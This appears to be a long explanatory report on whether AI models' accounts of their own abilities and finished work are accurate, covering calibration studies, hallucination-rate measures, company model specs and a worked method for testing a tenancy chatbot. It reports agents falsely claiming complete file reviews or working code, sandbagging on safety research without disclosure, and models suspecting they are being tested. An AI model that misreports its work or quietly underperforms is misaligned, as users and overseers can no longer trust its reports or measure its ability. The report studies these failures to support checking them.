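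One task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how finished work might mislead. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45 percent, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing tidy, plausible code, but the code failed.

Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through the work to 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three-quarters. Its success rate was 27 percent, so its average estimate was exactly right at some point in the second half. An accurate average would not have helped anyone choose which tasks to stop, because the model's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by only 38 on those it failed.

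The researchers also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad code. Rescaling the model's original estimates to match its record could correct its calibration more effectively, but doesn't change which tasks it ranks highest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with the instruction, though this too could be chance. Training may achieve more, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that it can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal.

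Asking several models may not catch these errors. When the three models made their predictions before the work, they agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

People who ask a chatbot a factual question rarely ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, so its choice to answer or decline is usually the only sign of how confident it is. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this choice with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions on subjects including health, law, business and software. A model can answer each question or say that it doesn't know.

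Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined).

The rate leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the remaining questions, not that 59 percent of its answers are false.

That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50 percent at maximum effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 11 percent at high effort (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4 percent.

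A low rate is not proof of self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 percent. At the other extreme, Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than any other model, 79 percent. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore get about 12 percent wrong, and its hallucination rate works out at

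12 ÷ 21 ≈ 57 percent.

Fable 5.2 guesses on most of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there aren't many of them.

The net score rewards answers as the dollar contracts do, with one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong one and nothing for declining. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, it is certain of 70 answers, has a 60 percent chance of being right on another 20, and has no idea about the last 10. If it answers the first 90, it gets 82 right and 8 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 8 ÷ 18, or 44 percent, and its net score is 74. If it answers only the 70 it is certain of, its hallucination rate is zero, but its net score is only 70.

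A rate near 50 percent can therefore come from sensible guessing or from overconfidence, and readers can't tell which from the published rate alone. The consequences of a wrong answer matter more. A guess that is 60 percent likely to be right is fine in a pub quiz, but a patient asking whether two drugs are safe together would be better off with "I don't know".

Companies also publish their own hallucination rates. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and changed it to 2 percent within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured 51 percent for the same model that month. Both figures could be correct, since the two organizations used different measures. As with Pieces Technologies' error rate for hospital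 notes, customers can learn little from the number without its definition, and one who saw only "2 percent" would get a very different impression of how often the model makes things up from one who saw only "51 percent".

### Reporting work that never happened

An agent can make an honest mistake when it forecasts the future, but if it says it has read a file it never opened, it contradicts its own record of what it did.

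*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents claim to have reviewed more than they did. The researchers gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each job were short enough for every model to take in at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how much it had covered. The researchers checked these reports against logs of what each agent had read, counting a whole file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

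Even so, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, they claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent they didn't mention the gap. The table gives the results for five of the models:

| Per 100 runs | Saw every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
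| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but its reports omitted the gap in more than half of all runs. A manager who approved a software release after reading such a report would be no better informed than if the report had contained a false claim.

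The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen every file. Agents that reported an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs and designed them to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

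A study of everyday use found a lower rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had given to software developers. They found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. One researcher judged each report and another verified the judgments.

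Many false claims appeared alongside real work. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place. In another, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Sorting these out took 4.3 further messages from the developer on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These figures cover only problems that someone noticed, so they don't measure the effects of unnoticed ones.

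An agent's admission of failure may be more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to have completed its task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but that version had never run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion.

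A company that advertises how often its agent finishes a job can't use the agent's own reports as evidence. Claude Fable 5 saw every file in 47 of 100 reviews and falsely reported doing so in another 39. If it also reported a complete review in all 47, counting its reports would give a completion rate of 86 percent instead of 47.

### Are newer models better?

A model can become less overconfident without getting any better at predicting which tasks it will succeed at. If it gives every task a 90 percent chance of success and its actual success rate rises from 40 to 85 percent, its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 5, but its AUROC stays at 0.5, which is chance level. Testing the same model on harder tasks would make it look overconfident again. Comparisons between model generations therefore need the same tasks and more than one measure.

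The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues meets both conditions. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discriminatory power seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend on either measure, but several had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models, so the Claude models were improving from a low starting point. In the contract experiment, the more capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Neither this study nor the one by Kaddour and colleagues tested the models that companies now sell as their best, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

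Newer evidence on guessing is more encouraging. When Artificial Analysis introduced its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, on a harder version, Claude Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for each wrong one. Much of that improvement comes from greater knowledge, but some models have also become more likely to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

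GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent in November is worse than the earlier figure, but the two are not comparable because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong.

Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families reported incomplete reviews more honestly. The stronger GPT models still produced fewer misleading reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three tested, produced 56 per 100 runs, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly because it finished more of the reviews. When Sol left a review unfinished, its report was misleading 95 percent of the time, almost the same as Luna's 96 percent.

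Inaccurate reports also make up a growing share of developers' problems with coding agents, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). In the 20,574 real sessions it examined, they made up 22.6 percent of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted. That share could have grown even if inaccurate reports became no more common, provided that the agents' other mistakes became rarer.

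## How can a model's account of itself be made accurate and checked?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Both documents cover what a model tells people about itself, so outsiders can check the models against them.

### What the two companies want

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, includes honesty and transparency among its five basic values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), they mean being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August.

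In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Anthropic's Claude models to admit uncertainty or ignorance when it matters, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, a rule that resembles the FTC's net impression test. A chatbot that reads half of a contract and tells the user it "checked the contract" breaks this rule, even though it did check part of it.

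The constitution also allows Claude to decline all or part of a task, but Claude should not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Askell and Carlsmith call this deceptive sandbagging. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a related rule that models should make their errors and risks visible to the people who oversee them, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

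Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality. Claude then doesn't have to confirm that it is Claude, but it must not deny it, and it must not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. Role-play doesn't count as lying if both sides understand it as such. Claude could therefore play a psychiatrist in a user's story, but it could not tell a worried patient that a human was replying.

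In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify. But both companies state aims rather than error rates, so anyone checking a model's account of itself still has to decide how accurate it must be.

The documents are also not evidence that the models meet these aims. OpenAI writes, as quoted by KIberblick, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. When Smyth and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs, which plainly falls short of the constitution's aims.

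### Four kinds of statement

A chatbot that offers to review leases for American renters might make four kinds of statement about itself, and each needs a different check.

| Subject of the statement | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "I'm an AI, not a lawyer" | Facts the company already knows |
| General skill | "I can review a tenancy contract" | Results on a fair sample of contracts |
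| The present task | "I'm 90 percent sure I'll find every serious problem in this one" | Results of many forecasts made at 90 percent |
| Finished work | "I've read all 14 pages" | The software's log |

A single false statement by a model about its identity or the work it has finished is an error. But if a model forecasts a 90 percent chance of solving each problem in a set, one failure does not refute the forecast, because the model should fail about one time in ten. Accuracy on one kind of statement is also weak evidence of accuracy on others. A chatbot could admit to being an AI every time someone asks and still greatly overstate its legal skill.

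Companies can prevent many false reports of finished work without making the model more honest. For example, the software that runs a chatbot has a record of which pages it passed to the model, so it can print that list instead of relying on the model's report. A model's forecasts about itself are harder because no log contains the answer in advance, and most research has gone into improving them.

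### Making wrong answers expensive

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this scoring encourages developers to produce models that guess.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and charging it for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

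t ÷ (1 − t) points.

If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns it an average of

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Answering raises the model's expected score only if its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70 percent it should decline, because it would lose 0.2 points on average.

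The best strategy can change with the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. The model in the earlier example is certain of 70 answers out of 100, is 60 percent sure of another 20, and can only guess at the last 10. With Artificial Analysis's penalty of 1 point, it did best by answering 90 questions, for a score of 74. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same 90 answers earn only 82 − 24 = 58, and the model would do better to answer only the 70 it is certain of, for a score of 70.

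The threshold should therefore depend on how much a mistake would harm the user. A company might set it at 0.5 for trivia and at 0.9 for questions about whether an eviction notice is valid, where the penalty for a wrong answer would be 9 points.

The penalty rewards a model for answering only when it is likely to be right, but doesn't improve its estimate of when that is. If a model is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, it can only answer everything or nothing. The method also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, so it works for "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" but less well for a five-page review that is mostly right. The scoring has an effect only when developers use it to train models or to choose between them.

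### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' knowledge of their own capabilities. They trained six fairly small models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model.

First the researchers had each model attempt every question five times. They labeled a mathematics question solvable if the model got it right at least once. For multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess, they required three right answers.

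They then compared two ways of teaching the model to predict its label. In supervised training, the model imitates the correct decision, either alone or with a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and decision, then gets a reward of 1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

Finally, the researchers had the trained models attempt the questions again and compared each model's decisions with the new results. They had to retest because the same network both solves the questions and predicts whether it can, so training it to predict can change what it can solve. For example, training might teach a model to predict that it can solve a certain equation, but also make it worse at mathematics so that it no longer can. Its prediction would then be false even though it matches the old label.

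This damage was severe when the models learned from labels alone. On average, they kept 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 percent in science. Models that also learned to write explanations kept between 83 and 91 percent, and those trained by reinforcement learning kept essentially all of it.

Reinforcement learning also produced the best decisions in most comparisons. The score for decisions was the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "hand over", so a model could not do well by always giving the more common answer. On mathematics, the score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.51 to 0.80. The exceptions included the largest model, which did slightly better on science when it learned from explanations.

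A model can get its overall success rate right and still choose badly which questions to attempt. After one form of supervised training, the 4-billion-parameter model chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8 percent. But only 79 percent of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were correct. If it had attempted every question, 81.8 percent would have been correct. With reinforcement learning, 87.8 percent of its decisions were correct.

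Some of the skill in deciding which problems to attempt carried over to a new subject. Before training, the same model chose to attempt all 722 problems in a programming test, although it solved only 68 percent on a single try. After training on mathematics or science alone, its decisions improved, but it still chose to attempt about 90 percent of the problems.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues also checked whether the models had only learned which problems are hard for any model. A model's decisions on the programming problems tracked its own success more closely than they tracked an unrelated model's success, which suggests at least some knowledge specific to the model.

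A customer might object to the definition of "solvable". Under the rule for mathematics, one success in five tries is enough for customers to be told that the model can solve a question, but someone who asks once will probably get a wrong answer. A company using this method should base its labels on the success rate its customers need. It should also repeat the final check after any later training, which can change the model's ability. The experiments used small models and questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large commercial model that reviews contracts.

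### Asking how hard the task was

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) changed what they asked the models instead of changing the models themselves. They gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and recognizing emotions. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including its confidence, the effort the task had required and its ability to do the task.

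For most models, effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, each model's best scale beat confidence by about 0.07 AUROC for commercial models and 0.09 for models with downloadable weights. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven scales after seeing the results. But effort and ability did best too consistently for chance to be a likely explanation.

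Effort ratings were most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings were more informative on factual recall. This makes sense because a model can retrieve a wrong date as easily as a right one. Effort ratings were less optimistic than confidence ratings.

The models gave all these ratings after answering. In a further experiment on the harder tasks, they considered each question first and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28 percent of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, 32 percent of its answers were right, and this rose to 42 percent when it first considered effort, ability and confidence together. The improvement was worthwhile, but more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52 to 53 percent. Its ratings contained useful information, but it rarely acted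 on them.

A renter can't interpret an effort rating of 7 until the company converts it into a success rate, using records of how often the model failed at that rating. The company also can't average the scales, because averaging made the predictions worse than confidence alone. Formulas that Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted to past results did better. The researchers treat the ratings only as signals that predict failure, and leave open whether the ratings reflect anything the model observes about itself.

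### Checking the tenancy chatbot

The company behind the tenancy chatbot could use any of these methods, but it would still have to check whether the chatbot's statements are true.

The company should start by collecting the chatbot's statements about itself. The testers might ask in 20 different ways whether it can review a lease, including leading questions such as "You're basically a lawyer, right?" They would play several kinds of user, such as a nervous first-time renter and a landlord, and try each personality the product offers. This variety matters because, in Diep's experiment, models' honesty about being AI varied a great deal with the profession they were playing. If 15 percent of the replies promise to catch "any illegal clause" and the rest are modest, the company should test that promise too, because a significant minority of customers will see it.

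Next, the testers turn each statement into a prediction that could fail. "I can review a tenancy contract" could become "I will find every clause that housing lawyers consider unlawful or seriously risky, and I will wrongly flag no more than one fair clause per contract." The company should ask ordinary renters whether they understood the original statement to mean roughly this. If they expected more, the prediction is too easy to meet.

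Suppose the testers then collect 120 contracts, with 40 each for apartments, rooms in shared houses and lots for mobile homes. Two housing lawyers mark the problems in each contract separately, and a third settles disagreements. Some of the contracts should have no serious problems, so that the chatbot can't score well by flagging everything. The chatbot estimates its chance of success before each review. It reviews every contract five times, because its answers can vary and a customer gets only one of them.

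The results might look like this:

| Type of contract | Average confidence in advance | Reviews that met the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 91% | 88% |
| Room in a shared house | 90% | 70% |
| Mobile-home lot | 89% | 45% |

The chatbot's average success rate across all the contracts is 68 percent, but its rate is higher for apartments and much lower for mobile homes. Customers can't tell this from the chatbot's confidence.

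The chatbot's 200 reviews for each contract type cover only 40 contracts, and all five reviews of one contract may miss the same clause. If the repeated reviews mostly agree, the Wilson interval is about 74 to 95 percent for apartments and about 31 to 60 percent for mobile homes. The company can therefore be confident that the chatbot is worse at mobile-home contracts, but it can't promise 88 percent for apartments.

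The testers could check a chatbot's reports of finished work by removing a page from some of the contracts or making it unreadable. If the chatbot then reports that it checked the whole contract, the report is false, even if the page was harmless.

With these results, the company could replace what the chatbot tells users with an accurate statement: "In tests, I found all the serious problems in most apartment leases but missed some in about one in eight. I'm not reliable for mobile-home contracts." The company could put the test results in the chatbot's instructions so the chatbot doesn't have to estimate its own skill each time someone asks. The company would then have to repeat the first step to check whether the chatbot uses them.

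A chatbot's account of itself needs to be checked again after every update, because an update can change the chatbot's skill, its description of that skill, or both. Sometimes the company doesn't notice the change. According to OpenAI's release notes, in January 2026 it unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and it restored the earlier level on February 4. A product built on that setting could have been less accurate for weeks while still describing itself the same way.

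A full test after every small change would be too expensive, since two lawyers spending an hour on each of 120 contracts need 240 hours in total. The company could rerun the old contracts automatically after minor updates and pay for tests on new contracts after major updates. The new contracts are needed because repeatedly adjusting the chatbot to the same 120 may raise its score without making it better on other contracts.

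### Who should do the checking?

The company has the logs and knows when the product changes, but it benefits from a good result. Outsiders have less reason to judge the product generously, but they usually can't see the logs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to solve this problem by giving independent evaluators internal access.

In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information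 and request delays.

Redactions do little harm if the evaluators can state whether the missing material would change their conclusions. Delays can make a check on a model's self-description obsolete, because a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that customers no longer use. Statements outside the agreed scope get no independent check, however much access the evaluators have.

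Neither arrangement would help much with a tenancy chatbot that a small company builds on one of these models. The evaluators can study the underlying model, but the company writes the instructions and chooses the personality, and both affect what the chatbot claims. A university housing clinic would be a better checker. It could grade the chatbot's reviews of contracts that the clinic keeps secret from the company, and publish the results, while the company supplies the logs. The company could also describe its evidence beside its claims.

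### What if the model suspects a test?

A check is misleading if the model behaves better during it than with customers. Models often notice that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one British government evaluation, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

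This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model would misbehave, but less so for the tenancy chatbot. A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on it, and an ordinary lease gives few clues. Suspecting a test also wouldn't help a model find an illegal clause, unless it would otherwise have been careless. The chatbot's reports about its own work are more vulnerable, because a model can easily report a missing page in a test and ignore one in ordinary use.

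Models can also perform below their ability. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when similar work was presented as research on making models more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was holding back. The cause was apparently the subject of the work, not suspicion of a test, but the result shows that a single test can understate a model's ability. Presenting similar tasks in several ways, as OpenAI did, can reveal the gap.

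OpenAI's October Model Spec addresses part of the problem by telling models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like an evaluation. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. Even with that change, someone would still have to check whether models follow the rule.

The best check is to compare test results with ordinary use. The housing clinic could ask some customers for permission to examine their leases and the chatbot's reviews of them. If the chatbot found every serious problem in 88 percent of the test leases but only 60 percent of the customers' leases, the test result would be a poor guide to ordinary use. The model might have recognized the test, or the test leases might have been too easy. In either case, the company should stop using the 88 percent figure.

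### Warnings that tell the user something

The tenancy chatbot could avoid overstating its ability by ending every review with "I may be wrong, so please consult a lawyer." The statement is always true, but a renter learns nothing from it about their lease. A model that gives every task the same chance of success has the same fault.

Both companies have tried to reduce this kind of hedging. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary warnings among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful, and they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", according to its release notes. An update like this should come with a test of whether the model still gives useful warnings.

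A useful warning identifies the doubtful part and what to do about it, as in "I'm not sure the late fee in clause 14 is legal in Ohio, so ask a tenants' group before you sign." The company can measure whether such warnings appear on the reviews that need them. Suppose the chatbot reviews 100 leases and misses something serious in 16 of them. If it adds a warning to 20 reviews, including 12 of those 16, then 60 percent of the reviews with a warning missed something serious, compared with 5 percent (4 of 80) of those without one.

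If the 20 renters who got a warning took their leases to a legal aid office, the office would see 12 of the 16 people whose reviews had missed something serious. If all 100 got the same warning, most would probably ignore it, and the office couldn't see everyone who acted on it. But warning only 20 would leave four renters with a flawed review and no warning, so the chatbot should also tell people that about one in 20 of its unflagged reviews misses something serious.
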